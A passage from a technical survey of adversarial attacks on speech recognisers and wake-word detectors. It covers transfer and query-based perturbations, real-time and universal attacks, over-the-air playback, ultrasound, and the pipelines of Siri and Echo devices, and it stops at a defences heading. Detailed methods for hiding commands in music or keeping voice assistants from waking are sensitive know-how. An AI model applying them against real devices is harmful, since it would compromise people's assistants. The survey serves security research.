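The factor F sets the size of the change. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. This search needs no gradients, although the attacker could calculate the substitute's gradients exactly. The search is inefficient, but each trial runs on the attacker's own computer, so it takes time but uses no queries to the target model.

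Fan and colleagues report a fooling rate above 70%, higher than Deng and colleagues' results. However, the two experiments used different models, and the abstract gives neither the loudness of the perturbations nor the number of queries. Labelling 10,000 clips, for example, would take 10,000 queries, about a thousandth of the 11 million estimated for training a generator on queries.

### ZQ-Attack and full speech recognition

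Fang and colleagues show that targeted transfer is possible even for full transcription. Their method, ZQ-Attack, hides a spoken command in a song without querying the target. It works as follows:

1. Generate the command with a text-to-speech program and mix it quietly into the song. Find the position and lowest volume at which all four substitutes transcribe the command.
2. Use this quiet speech as the first perturbation.
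3. Go through the substitutes in random order. For each one, adjust the perturbation using gradients taken both at its current form and at the versions already adjusted for earlier substitutes.
4. Average the adjusted versions, keep the result if it fools all four substitutes, and repeat from step 3.

The limit on each sample is proportional to the song's amplitude at that point, so the perturbation is louder where the song can cover it. Two of the substitutes use convolutions and two use transformers. Generating one example takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

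Fang and colleagues tested ten commands on four online transcription services, including Microsoft's and OpenAI's. All ten worked on all four services, with an average SNR of 21.9 dB. Occam, the label-only search, also succeeded every time, but it needed 30,000 queries and left more noise, with an SNR of 12.5 dB. Using more substitute models raised the success rate from 81.25% with one to 98.75% with two and 100% with four, and made the perturbations quieter.

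These percentages are the share of commands for which at least one example produced exactly the right text. In a separate test with Siri and Alexa, Fang and colleagues made ten examples per command and played each up to three times from a nearby loudspeaker. Every command worked at least once, but on average only 6.6 of its ten examples worked. An attacker who can't query the target doesn't know beforehand which examples will work.

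Much of the transfer probably occurs because the perturbation begins as real speech, which any good recogniser can pick out. Fang and colleagues found signs that more accurate recognisers were easier to attack. People can sometimes hear the speech too. Through headphones, 38 listeners reported background speech in 46% of trials and recognised 23% of the commands after a second hearing. A similar attack on a keyword spotter could start by mixing a quiet "no" into a "yes", but a one-second clip has much less sound to mask the added word than the song used in ZQ-Attack.

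Abdullah and colleagues had concluded two years earlier that existing gradient attacks, when transferred, were unlikely to make real transcription systems produce a chosen output. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* also reports an exception for recognisers pre-trained on unlabelled speech. More recent work looks for other ways to improve transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of transfer to examples being made for one particular model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) converts speech into features, alters them and converts them back into sound, again without querying the target.

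The most effective substitute may be the model from which the target was made. Many organisations fine-tune public recognisers on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues made untargeted perturbations on the public originals and applied them to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% at an SNR of at least 27 dB. A keyword spotter fine-tuned from a public speech model, like Wav2KWS, could have the same weakness. An attacker would probably have to fine-tune their own spotter from that model first, because the public model doesn't output keywords. The attack doesn't apply to a small spotter trained from scratch, because it has no public original.

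### How much depends on the substitute

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of substitute matters. The second-smallest Whisper model had a word error rate of 4.5% on clean recordings. Perturbations made with PGD on the smallest Whisper model raised that rate to 43.8%, but those made on Speech2Text, a model from another family, raised it only to 8.8%. Both had an SNR of 30 dB. White noise at that level left the error rate at 4.5%, so the perturbation's shape caused the errors, not its loudness. The experiment by Deng and colleagues would benefit from a white-noise control, because its limit of 0.03 permits much louder noise.

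*Hearing the Unspoken* reports a similar divide between types of recogniser. Perturbations made on one recogniser that labels each frame of audio raised the word error rate of another of the same type from 2% to as much as 19%, but had almost no effect on Whisper, which writes out the text piece by piece. Wav2vec 2.0 was about twice as effective a substitute for HuBERT as HuBERT was for wav2vec 2.0.

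For keyword spotting, transfer and training on queries compare as follows:

| | Substitute trained on public data | Substitute trained on the target's labels | Generator trained with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | None | Perhaps thousands | Probably millions |
| Answers needed | None | Labels | Scores |
| Reported fooling rate | 52–59% (Deng and colleagues) | Over 70% (Fan and colleagues) | No comparable figure |
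| Control over the wrong label | Shown only for near-identical models | Not shown | Possible in principle |
| Main risk | Substitute too different | Copy inaccurate | Too many queries |

A generator trained on queries gets its loss from the target model's output, so the attacker finds out during training when a perturbation doesn't work and can correct it. With a substitute, the loss can fall to nearly zero while the target model's output stays the same. This matters most for targeted attacks, because they need both models to make the same mistake, while an untargeted attack on a 35-word spotter succeeds with any of the 34 wrong labels.

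An attacker who only wants to stop a device from recognising its wake word doesn't need that control, and the device wouldn't return the scores needed to estimate gradients. A substitute is therefore more realistic. Time Shuffle still computes each perturbation step by step, but the attacker could also use substitutes to train several generators like FAPG, then use a small number of queries to find which works best on the target.

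## Attacking speech while it is being spoken

FAPG can't attack live speech because it needs the whole word as input. An attacker who acts before the word ends has to work from only the part they have heard, and the earlier they act, the shorter that part is. Suppose a word lasts from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds into a clip, and computing and playing a sound takes 0.05 seconds. An attacker who listens until 0.45 seconds has heard half of the word and can still change its last 0.2 seconds. Listening until 0.6 seconds lets them hear 80% of the word but leaves only its last 0.05 seconds to change.

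Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, describe real-time attacks as a trade-off between observation and action. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the word and learns more as the clip plays, but can alter only the audio still to come. They can keep revising a guess while the person speaks, or forgo listening and prepare a universal perturbation.

### Learning when to make a noise

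In the attack by Gong and colleagues, the perturbation at sample t depends only on sound that arrived earlier, minus a delay of d samples for computing and playing it:

δₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ₋d₋₁) if t > d + 1, and δₜ = 0 otherwise

With a delay of 0.01 seconds (d = 160), the perturbation at sample 8,000 can depend only on samples 1 to 7,839. The attacker has to find a function g that works under this restriction.

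Training g by trial and error is hard because the target's answer only means something once the clip is complete, and it doesn't show which of the earlier choices helped. Gong and colleagues instead train g to imitate a slow attack that sees the whole clip. They also simplify the perturbation to five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long and with the same value added to every sample. The attacker fixes the loudness beforehand and chooses only when each burst starts. The method has four steps:

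1. For each training clip, the slow attack searches for the five start times that most reduce the probability of the original label. It uses differential evolution, the same kind of search that Fan and colleagues ran on their substitute.
2. The attacker pairs these five times with every possible beginning of the clip, from its first sample alone to all 16,000.
3. A recurrent network, which reads the sound frame by frame and keeps a memory of earlier frames, learns to predict the five times from any of these beginnings.
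4. During the attack, the network updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds. It plays a burst as soon as the predicted time has arrived or already passed.

The slow attack needs score-based access and, according to Gong and colleagues, can call the target "an unlimited number of times". It tries 10 candidates in each of 75 rounds, or about 750 queries per clip. Gong and colleagues ran it on more than 20,000 clips, which comes to at least 15 million queries, somewhat more than the 11 million estimated above for training a generator. The imitating network sends no queries during the attack, but an attacker who sees only labels couldn't have used the slow attack to produce the network's training examples.

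The target was the Sainath-Parada CNN, trained on ten words from Speech Commands, with 88.7% accuracy. At a burst amplitude of 1, the largest value a file can hold, the network changed the predicted label of 43.5% of clips, while the slow attack changed 90.5%. These clips were new to the network but were in the target's training data. On clips new to both, the network's rate was 42.2%. At most other amplitudes, the network achieved 30–50% of the slow attack's rate. Gong and colleagues added the bursts to files and did not play them aloud. They acknowledge that the bursts are audible even at low amplitudes, but compare them to the buzzing and interference people are used to hearing from loudspeakers.

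The timing errors suggest that the need to act early explains little of the gap between the two attacks. On average, the network played a burst 0.1135 seconds away from the time the slow attack had chosen. When it received the whole clip before predicting, its average error was still 0.1091 seconds, about eleven times the length of a burst. Most of the error therefore comes from the network imitating the slow attack imperfectly. One cause is that differential evolution is random and can choose different times for the same clip, which gives the network inconsistent training examples.

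It is also unclear how many of the network's successes depended on the speech it received, because Gong and colleagues compare it with random noise, which it clearly beats, but not with bursts at five fixed times chosen to work well on average. Before any speech arrives, the network predicts nearly the same times for every clip, and in one example they show, it played three of the five bursts before its prediction settled.

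### Predicting longer speech

Research on transcription gives better evidence that listening to the speech helps an attack. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2022) describes a network meant to protect conversations from automatic eavesdropping. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of perturbation, to be played half a second later. In training, it learns to produce perturbations that should work on whatever speech is likely to follow, without trying to predict the speech itself.

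The network generates each perturbation in 0.014 seconds. It raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%. When Chiquier and colleagues ran PGD on earlier speech and applied the result to the speech that followed, the rate was only 20.5%. With the full recording available in advance, PGD reached 100.9%, which is possible because inserted words also count as errors. Swapping the network's perturbations between recordings reduced the error rate from 80.2% to 35.0%, so the network had adapted its output to the particular input speech. The attack was weaker on wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser not used to train the network, where it raised the error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%.

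*Hearing the Unspoken* adds a language model to predict the next words from a transcript of the speech so far. A generator receives both the audio and the prediction. At its best setting, the attack raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6% at an SNR of 20 dB, about three times the rate under a reimplementation of Chiquier and colleagues' attack. The whole process takes 0.6 seconds on average for a three-second perturbation.

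Neither method suits a wake word well. People often say a wake word after a silence, so there may be no earlier speech to predict it from. A one-second keyword clip is also shorter than the two seconds of input that Chiquier and colleagues' network takes. They found that longer words were generally easier to disrupt and that some short ones, such as "held" and "often", were unaffected. Prediction could be more useful against the request that follows the wake word.

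### One sound for every word

To make a universal perturbation for a target label t, the attacker solves one problem for all clips:

find the δ that minimises the average of −log Pₜ(x + δ) over the training clips, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Since δ can't adapt to the word, it has to push "yes", "left" and "stop" towards the same label. Xie and colleagues solve this problem with UAPG, which reuses their trained generator. They replace the clip at the generator's input with a vector U of the same length, which starts out random. Each training step then works as follows:

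1. Pick a target label at random and join its feature map to the generator.
2. Pass U through the generator and clip the output to ±0.03. This is the universal perturbation for that label.
3. Add it to 100 different training clips and run the target model on them.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust U. The generator, the feature maps and the target model all stay as they are.

After 8,000 steps, the attacker has one vector from which the generator makes ten perturbations, one per command. Xie and colleagues adjusted this vector rather than the 16,000 samples of δ because they expected that a generator that had learned what perturbations generally look like would produce ones that work on many clips. They did not report results for adjusting δ directly, so the generator's benefit remains untested.

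UAPG reached a targeted success rate of 89.90% on speech commands with access to the target's parameters, and its perturbations averaged −30 dB relative to the speech. FAPG, which takes each clip as input, reached 97.77% on the same model, so working without the clip lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The untargeted universal attack by Vadillo and Santana had a fooling rate of 52.78% in the same comparison.

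Xie and colleagues also trained UAPG on a substitute model, a CNN from *Hello Edge*, and tested the perturbations on the Sainath-Parada CNN, where the fooling rate was 73.48%. They don't report how often that CNN gave the attacker's chosen label, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can control the output after transfer.

They present the 73.48% as an improvement of 30 percentage points over the 43.5% of Gong and colleagues, a figure they took from the earlier paper. The two tests differ in several ways:

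| | Gong and colleagues | UAPG, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the target CNN | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Access | Scores from the target, millions of queries | Substitute model, no queries |
| Added sound | Five bursts, 0.05 s in all, amplitude 1 | Full second, amplitude up to 0.03 |
| What the attacker chooses | Five start times | 16,000 samples |
| Counted as fooled | Label changes | Label is wrong |
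| Fooling rate | 43.5% | 73.48% |

The different definitions of success don't explain the gap. The target mislabels 10.8% of clips without any attack, and if all of these stayed wrong, UAPG fooled it on about 70% of the others. Loudness doesn't explain the gap either, because the five bursts carry over 50 times as much energy as UAPG. The sum of the squared samples is 800 for the bursts and at most 14.4 for UAPG.

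However, the attacker could set only five numbers in one test and 16,000 in the other. The comparison shows that a carefully shaped sound works better than a few bursts of crude noise, but it gives little evidence on whether an attacker should listen first. UAPG's test also started the perturbation exactly when the clip started, whereas someone attacking a live device doesn't know when the victim will speak.

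### Must the sound line up with the word?

Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019), a different research group from the one above, measured in *AudiDoS* how bad timing affects an attack on a keyword spotter. In their scenario, a phone near the victim's device repeatedly plays a one-second sound to make the device misunderstand whatever the victim says. This is an untargeted, white-box denial-of-service attack.

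Their method doesn't use the labels at all. It looks for a sound that strongly activates every layer of the network at once:

L(δ) = −log [l₁(x + δ) · l₂(x + δ) · … · l_K(x + δ)]

Here l_k is the average absolute output of layer k, and the attack minimises L. Normally a word activates only some of the units in a layer, and the next layer relies on this pattern. If the perturbation activates the other units too, the pattern becomes hard to recognise. During training, the attacker also rotates the perturbation by random amounts, moving the end of the sound to its beginning, so that it doesn't depend on a particular alignment.

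The target was a CNN that recognises 35 words from Speech Commands with an error rate of 3.4%. To test timing, Gong, Ramos and colleagues rotated the finished perturbation in steps of 0.1 seconds and averaged the error rates over ten rotations:

| Limit per sample | Relative loudness | Random noise | Perturbation, aligned | Perturbation, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −33 dB | 24.2% | 75.3% | 63.2% |
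| 0.02 | −27 dB | 30.7% | 87.3% | 78.0% |

The sound doesn't have to line up with the word, but bad timing reduces the attack's success rate by 9 to 12 percentage points even when the attacker has trained for it. The true drop is slightly larger, because the tenth rotation brings the sound back to its original position. Without that rotation, the average at the louder setting would be about 77%. The noise column shows that random noise with the same limit already makes this spotter wrong on a quarter to a third of clips, so the shape of the perturbation accounts for only part of the errors.

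The rotated figures are closer to what an attacker could expect on a real device. When a spotter evaluates overlapping windows of a continuous stream, the repeating sound is rotated differently in each window, so no single alignment lasts for the whole word. For the same reason, UAPG's 73.48% probably overstates how well its perturbations would work on live speech, especially since Xie and colleagues did not train them with rotations.

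Gong, Ramos and colleagues also played the louder sound from a phone while two other devices played 100 test words, without any synchronisation. The error rate was 78% for words from one device and 74% for words from the other. Without an attack, the error rates were already 37% and 20%, and with random noise they were 48% for both devices. The attack therefore raised the error rate by 26 to 30 percentage points more than random noise did.

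They ran a separate test on transcription with DeepSpeech2, using a 0.02-second perturbation that repeated continuously and so could never be far out of alignment with the speech. Bad timing lowered the word error rate only from 99.9% to 99.1%. But random noise also produced a word error rate of 93.2%, so no attack could do much better than noise on this target.

*AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea of a short, repeating sound to keyword spotters. If a perturbation repeats every few hundredths of a second, shifting it in time by a full period changes nothing, so any shift is equivalent to one of less than a period. The attacker therefore doesn't have to train with many random shifts, but can adjust far fewer numbers in the perturbation. In tests with 100 repeating and 100 unrestricted perturbations, the repeating ones lost less of their effect when shifted.

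The effect of requiring the perturbation to repeat depends on the target network. On a network that uses MFCCs, the repeating perturbation had a fooling rate of 53%, against 74% for an unrestricted one. On a network that reads the waveform directly, it reached 95.7%, against 73%. The best unrestricted perturbation must be at least as strong as the best repeating one, since an unrestricted search could also find the repeating one. Fakih and colleagues plausibly explain the higher rate by suggesting that the restricted problem is easier to search. Their repeating perturbations also transferred between the two networks almost without loss. One made on the MFCC network fooled the waveform network on 95.4% of clips, and one made on the waveform network fooled the MFCC network on 51%.

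A third option is a short pulse. *AdvPulse* (2020) trains a perturbation of less than a second over many random start times, so the attacker can play it at any point during speech. According to *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), *AdvPulse* was tested on commands from ten classes and on speaker recognition, with one chosen label at a time.

Liu and colleagues avoid overlapping the speech by playing a sound of about one second just before someone speaks or during a pause. The attack is white-box and targets transcription. In tests on audio files, one version made 13 recognisers begin the transcript with a phrase the attacker chose in 97.6% of attempts on average, and another replaced the entire transcript in 93.4%. The attack also worked in a room where five people were talking freely. For that setting, they had trained the sound with up to two seconds of silence before and after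 it so that its timing would matter less.

Replacing the transcript works on recognisers that write text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. If the sound makes such a recogniser write the attacker's sentence and then an end-of-transcript marker, the recogniser stops before it transcribes the victim's words. This does not work on a keyword spotter, which has no transcript to end and processes sound in a moving window that drops earlier sound. A voice assistant could still be vulnerable after it wakes, when it passes the request to a full recogniser.

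### Universal attacks from 2025 and 2026

UAPG's training and the always-on attack both use a model's exact gradients. In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) find a universal perturbation using only queries. Their attack again targets transcription and is intended for maritime radio. A genetic algorithm evolves a four-second block of noise bursts, which the attacker repeats to cover a recording of any length. The algorithm scores each candidate block by how much it changes the transcripts of several training recordings, minus a penalty if the noise is too loud.

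With 100 candidates, 30 generations and ten recordings, the search takes about 30,000 queries. With the noise limited to half the speech's energy, the average word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 7.1% to 50.5%. Random bursts like those the search started from had almost no effect. A perturbation evolved on a single recording still gave an average error rate of 39.5% on other recordings. Whisper was considerably more resistant. The noise is clearly audible, but 19 listeners made far fewer transcription errors than the recogniser.

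Reif and colleagues didn't attack a keyword spotter, but their approach has an advantage for an attacker who sees only labels. Although a single label rarely changes, the number of mislabelled clips among a hundred can rise one at a time, which gives the search a score to improve. Each candidate would require a hundred queries.

In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) relied on transfer instead. They used a small Whisper model and several speaker-recognition models to make a universal perturbation against systems that check both the words and the speaker's identity. It made three commercial transcription services get at least half of the characters wrong in 84%, 84% and 60% of recordings. The average SNR was −7 dB, so the noise had about five times the power of the speech. A program that estimates listeners' ratings of sound quality gave the result 1.63 out of 5. Such a sound might disable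 a voice assistant, but anyone in the room would notice it.

A universal sound could also cause a false activation. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports one that makes a language model with audio input recognize "Hey Qwen" regardless of what was said. It worked on 78–79% of recordings from two speech collections but on only 61.0% of Speech Commands clips, possibly because these last just a second. Random noise never triggered the phrase. Because the target is a large general-purpose model, the result doesn't show how easily such a sound would trigger a small wake-word detector.

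## Playing the perturbation through a loudspeaker

A perturbation that works as a file can fail when a loudspeaker plays it, because the microphone doesn't record the same 16,000 samples the attacker computed. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the signal, and these changes differ from place to place.

Loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies and cut out others, so part of a perturbation may never reach the model. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, limit the perturbation to frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz, where they observed less distortion. That range excludes the noise above 7 kHz that Taori and colleagues added in their search.

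Sound also reaches the microphone by several paths. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds (160 samples) later and mixes with other sound arriving at that moment. A room's impulse response, the recording a microphone would make of a single sharp click, describes all these reflections. To simulate playback in that room, the attacker convolves the clip with the impulse response, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the clip.

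Suppose a loudspeaker plays a perturbation of three samples, (0.02, −0.01, 0.01), in a room with one echo at half strength. If the echo arrives one sample late, it cancels the second sample, and the microphone records (0.02, 0, 0.005, 0.005). If it arrives two samples late, it doubles the third sample, and the microphone records (0.02, −0.01, 0.02, −0.005, 0.005). A perturbation tuned to one room may therefore have little effect in another.

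Doubling the distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone lowers the direct sound by about 6 dB but hardly changes the level of the echoes, so echoes make up more of the recording. Distance can also change how loud the perturbation is relative to the speech. If one loudspeaker plays both, they weaken together. If a person is speaking live, the ratio depends on where the person and the loudspeaker are, and the attacker controls only the loudspeaker's position.

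### Averaging the loss over simulated rooms

Yakura and Sakuma's solution is to look for one perturbation that works in many rooms, an approach they took from attacks on image classifiers with printed pictures:

find the δ that minimises the average of loss(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w) + c · ‖δ‖ over h and w

B is the filter that keeps 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, h is an impulse response drawn from a collection of 615, and ∗ stands for convolution. The random noise w represents background noise and the imperfections of the equipment, and c sets how strongly the attack penalises large perturbations. Averaging over all rooms at every step would take too long, so the attack uses a random sample of them.

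An attacker who estimates gradients from queries could use the same method, because the simulated room is the attacker's own code and the chain rule can combine its gradient with the estimated one.

Yakura and Sakuma had access to the parameters of their target, the transcription model DeepSpeech. They hid three phrases in two four-second pieces of music, then played the results from a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone and, separately, over FM radio. For each combination they saved 500 versions from different stages of the optimisation and played each version ten times, which took more than 18 hours. The table gives the SNR of the quietest version that met each standard on both the loudspeaker and the radio:

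| Music | Hidden phrase | Worked every time | Worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, cello | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| Bach, cello | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach, cello | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City, song | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City, song | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City, song | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

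The perfect scores somewhat overstate reliability, because the versions were selected for having them. A version that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all twenty plays, so some of those selected from the 500 candidates may be less reliable than their scores suggest. To make this selection, an attacker would need a copy of the target and a quiet room for 18 hours.

None of the three techniques worked alone. For "hello world", the filter and the random noise together were enough for a successful attack, but only at an SNR of about −4 dB, with the perturbation louder than the music. Adding the impulse responses of simulated rooms raised the SNR to 9.3 dB for the Bach and 11.8 dB for the song, which cut the perturbation's power by factors of about 22 and 36.

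In an online listening test with 25 people per example, 32% to 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal. Nobody could make out the hidden phrase, and at most 8% picked it from a list of eight.

### A fast attack on a keyword spotter, played aloud

Huang, Yu and colleagues report no loudspeaker test in the abstract for their 2022 generator, but three of them had worked on one two years earlier. In *Audio Adversarial Examples Generation with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network in two steps to attack a keyword spotter. The network produced adversarial examples more than 400 times as fast as the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a comparable success rate. Its average success rate over the air was 40.3%, which rose to 84.3% after they added constraints to counter the distortions of playback.

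The improvement is large, and it suggests that a network can learn during training to allow for playback, so that the attack itself stays fast. The speed ratio says less, because it depends on the settings of the Carlini-Wagner attack, as it did for FAPG. The abstract doesn't describe the constraints, which could resemble the simulated rooms above or be something simpler. It also leaves out:

- the keyword spotter and whether the attacker knows its parameters,
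- whether the attack is targeted,
- the loudness of the perturbations, and
- the loudspeaker, microphone, room and distance.

The 40.3% success rate is surprisingly high for perturbations that were not prepared for playback. Yakura and Sakuma report that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for transcription had no success over the air. A keyword spotter chooses from a short list of labels, which may explain part of the difference. If the attack is untargeted, some of the 40.3% may also be mistakes the spotter would make without the perturbation, which only a test with unaltered clips played aloud could show.

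### How deployed wake-word systems are built

In most attack experiments, the keyword spotter receives a single channel of audio and returns a probability for every label. A smart speaker combines the signals from several microphones and cleans up the sound before it reaches the detector, and another model may then check the detector's decision. The owner sees whether the device responds but not the label probabilities.

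Apple's *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings* describes a speaker with six microphones. Its own music can be 30 to 40 dB louder at the microphones than a distant voice, so the system first subtracts the loudspeaker's output (echo cancellation). It then removes late reverberation, suppresses noise from particular directions, and splits the sound into separate streams, ideally one per source. The "Hey Siri" detector scores every stream, and the best one goes to the speech recogniser. When another person was talking nearby, choosing between streams reduced the share of missed wake phrases by 29 percentage points compared with noise suppression alone.

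Amazon's *Audio Hardware Configurations* recommends at least two microphones and echo cancellation for devices that should respond from up to 2.75 metres away. For devices with more than two microphones, it also recommends beamforming, which favours sound from the talker's direction.

How well these steps work depends on where the perturbation is played. Echo cancellation removes only sound that the device plays, so it does nothing against an attacker's loudspeaker elsewhere in the room. Beamforming and source separation can weaken a perturbation that comes from a different direction than the victim's voice. When an attacker plays an altered recording, they can't separate the word from the perturbation because both come from the same loudspeaker.

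The first detector is small. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental activations, found that an Amazon Echo's model for the wake word "Computer" takes up less than 2 MB. Makers therefore add further checks. On an iPhone, a low-power detector runs all the time and passes possible matches to a larger model on the main processor. A speaker-recognition model then compares the voice with the owner's, and later models use the whole request to predict whether the user was addressing Siri.

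Amazon does its second check on a server. According to Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, the device sends the wake word, the half-second before it and the speech that follows. If the server doesn't find the wake word, it discards the audio. It then signals the device to close the stream and turn off its blue light, according to *Enable Wake Word Verification*.

A second check makes false activations harder but doesn't protect against an attack that keeps the device from waking. Suppose a perturbation that imitates the wake word fools each of two models 60% of the time, independently. It passes both checks only 36% of the time. A perturbation that hides the wake word from each model 60% of the time, also independently, succeeds 84% of the time, because the device stays asleep if either model misses the word. An attacker who wants to keep the device from waking can concentrate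 on the small first detector, since the later models never run if it misses the word.

### Music that stops an Echo from waking

In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked that first detector on a real Amazon Echo. They had neither its parameters nor its scores, and they judged that estimating its gradient would take too many resources. Instead, they built a substitute from Amazon's published descriptions of the architecture, trained it on general speech and on recordings of ten people saying "Alexa", and relied on the attack transferring to the Echo.

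The perturbation is a sequence of synthetic guitar notes. The synthesiser is a formula with known derivatives, so PGD can adjust the pitch and volume of each note to make the substitute model miss the wake word. The loss is averaged over simulated rooms and also penalises sound that the speech wouldn't mask. Music optimised without the simulated rooms had no effect on the Echo.

In a home, two testers said "Alexa" at about 70 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing) while a laptop played the music. They stood 1.3 to 3.1 metres from the Echo, in three directions relative to the laptop. Adding up the 90 attempts at each combination of volume and laptop distance gives the share of wake words to which the Echo still responded:

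| Volume of the music | Laptop at 1.4 m | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 60 dBA | 0% | 11% | 19% |
| 50 dBA | 17% | 24% | 28% |
| 40 dBA | 37% | 39% | 43% |

Ordinary sounds had almost no effect. With the laptop at 2.3 metres and 70 dBA, the Echo responded to 96% to 99% of wake words during real guitar music, random synthetic music and random single notes. This control makes the experiment convincing because it rules out loudness as the explanation for the perturbation's effect.

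The Echo's seven microphones helped only a little. It responded to 16% of wake words when the voice and the music came from the same direction and to 23% when they came from opposite sides. Timing mattered far more. The Echo always responded when the music began a second after the wake word and never when it began a second before. When the music looped continuously, the Echo responded to 4% of wake words, compared with 16% in the main test at the same distance and volume, so results evidently varied between sessions.

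The paper's headline result is a fall in the F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0%. F1 combines recall, the share of wake words detected, with precision, the share of detections that were correct. Recall fell from 92% to 10%. The reported precision of 11% would mean about eight false detections for every correct one, but Li and colleagues write that false detections were relatively uncommon, so recall is the safer figure.

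The test used one product and two voices, and Amazon has since changed its hardware. Amazon (2026) says the chips in its current Echo speakers improve wake-word detection by nearly 50%, and Android Authority reports that the chip in the Echo Dot Max also runs the microphone array and filters out background noise. It is unknown whether the 2019 music would still work on these speakers.

### Words that sound like the wake word

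An attacker who wants to wake a device may not need a perturbation, because phrases that sound like the wake phrase, such as "Okay, poodle", can be enough. To find them, the attacker only has to play words aloud and watch the device.

*LeakyPick* (2020) describes such a search on an Echo Dot, which reliably reacted to 89 words other than "Alexa". The researchers measured similarity by converting each word into a code for its pronunciation and counting the letters that would have to change to turn it into the code for "Alexa". For 52 of the 89 words, at least three letters would have to change, so many of the words did not sound much like "Alexa".

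The experiment counted a reaction when the device's light came on within two seconds. On a device with Amazon's server check, the light can come on and then go off when the server rejects the word. The local detector accepted the 89 words, but this result doesn't establish how many would have let a command through.

*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested imitation wake words on four assistants. A genetic algorithm generated the candidate words, and a synthetic male voice spoke them. The best imitations woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. They sounded so similar to the real wake words that people might confuse the two, which makes them less useful for a hidden attack. The survey also found that Apple and Google devices were sensitive to how a person speaks, so a synthetic voice had difficulty passing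 their speaker verification.

### Disguising the perturbation as an echo

Instead of training a perturbation to survive echoes, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvReverb*, make the perturbation itself sound like an echo. They replace the usual sum x + δ with a convolution:

altered clip = x ∗ r

The attack starts with a real room's impulse response r and adjusts it until the model outputs the target label. A penalty keeps r close to the original response. The attack uses a separate version of r for each speech sound in the clip and blends the pieces where they meet to avoid clicks.

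The target for keyword spotting was BC-ResNet, which was trained on 35 words and had 95.3% accuracy. An attack with access to the model's parameters had a targeted success rate of 99%. The SNR was 30.3 dB relative to the same clip in an ordinary simulated room, but below −4 dB relative to the original recording, because any reverberation changes the waveform a great deal.

Chen and colleagues also ran a black-box version. It measures the model's scores in 50 random directions to estimate the gradient at the model's input, then passes that gradient back through the convolution to r, much as training a generator passes it back to the weights. The attack made BC-ResNet output the chosen keyword in 93% of attempts when the carrier was music instead of speech. Across keyword spotting, speaker identification and transcription, one example took between 2,300 and 63,103 queries.

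Thirty volunteers listened to clips through earphones and from a loudspeaker half a metre away, and rated how likely each was to be a noisy adversarial example. At the best threshold for telling adversarial clips from the others, the ratings had an equal error rate of 37%, where guessing would give 50%. For perturbations limited only in amplitude or energy, the rate was 6% to 7%. The loudspeaker was used to test the listeners, and the attack's success rates appear to come from audio files. An altered clip played aloud would pick up a real echo on top of the artificial one, and how well the attack would then work is unknown.

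### Moving the perturbation out of hearing

Some attacks play the perturbation as ultrasound, which people in the room can't hear. Microphones don't respond exactly in proportion to the sound that reaches them, and this distortion can turn the ultrasonic signal into an audible-range one in the recording, so the perturbation reaches the speech model.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *IUAC*, combine this effect with a universal perturbation meant to override any command a user gives a smart speaker. They report an average success rate of 96% and, on real voice systems, a rate 4.52 times that of the best previous attack. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the previous attack must have succeeded at most 22% of the time in that comparison. The abstract omits the actual rate on real systems, the device names, the distances and whether the attack also affects the wake word.

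Researchers also report a longer range for ultrasound. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), the attack on speech recognition reaches up to 10 metres, compared with 0.3 to 4 metres for earlier adversarial attacks. An audible universal perturbation can work in noisy surroundings. *AdvPulse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports average success rates of 89.6% indoors and 76.0% inside vehicles with engine and road noise. Neither paper's figures measure how often a commercial wake-word detector fails, and of these attacks only the guitar music was tested directly on one.

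## Defences and how they are tested

A defence against adversarial audio either tries to recover the right label or rejects clips that look altered. Rejection can stop a false activation or a wrong command. It doesn't help when an attacker wants to keep a device from waking, because the device stays asleep whether it misses the wake word or rejects the clip.

### Altering the audio

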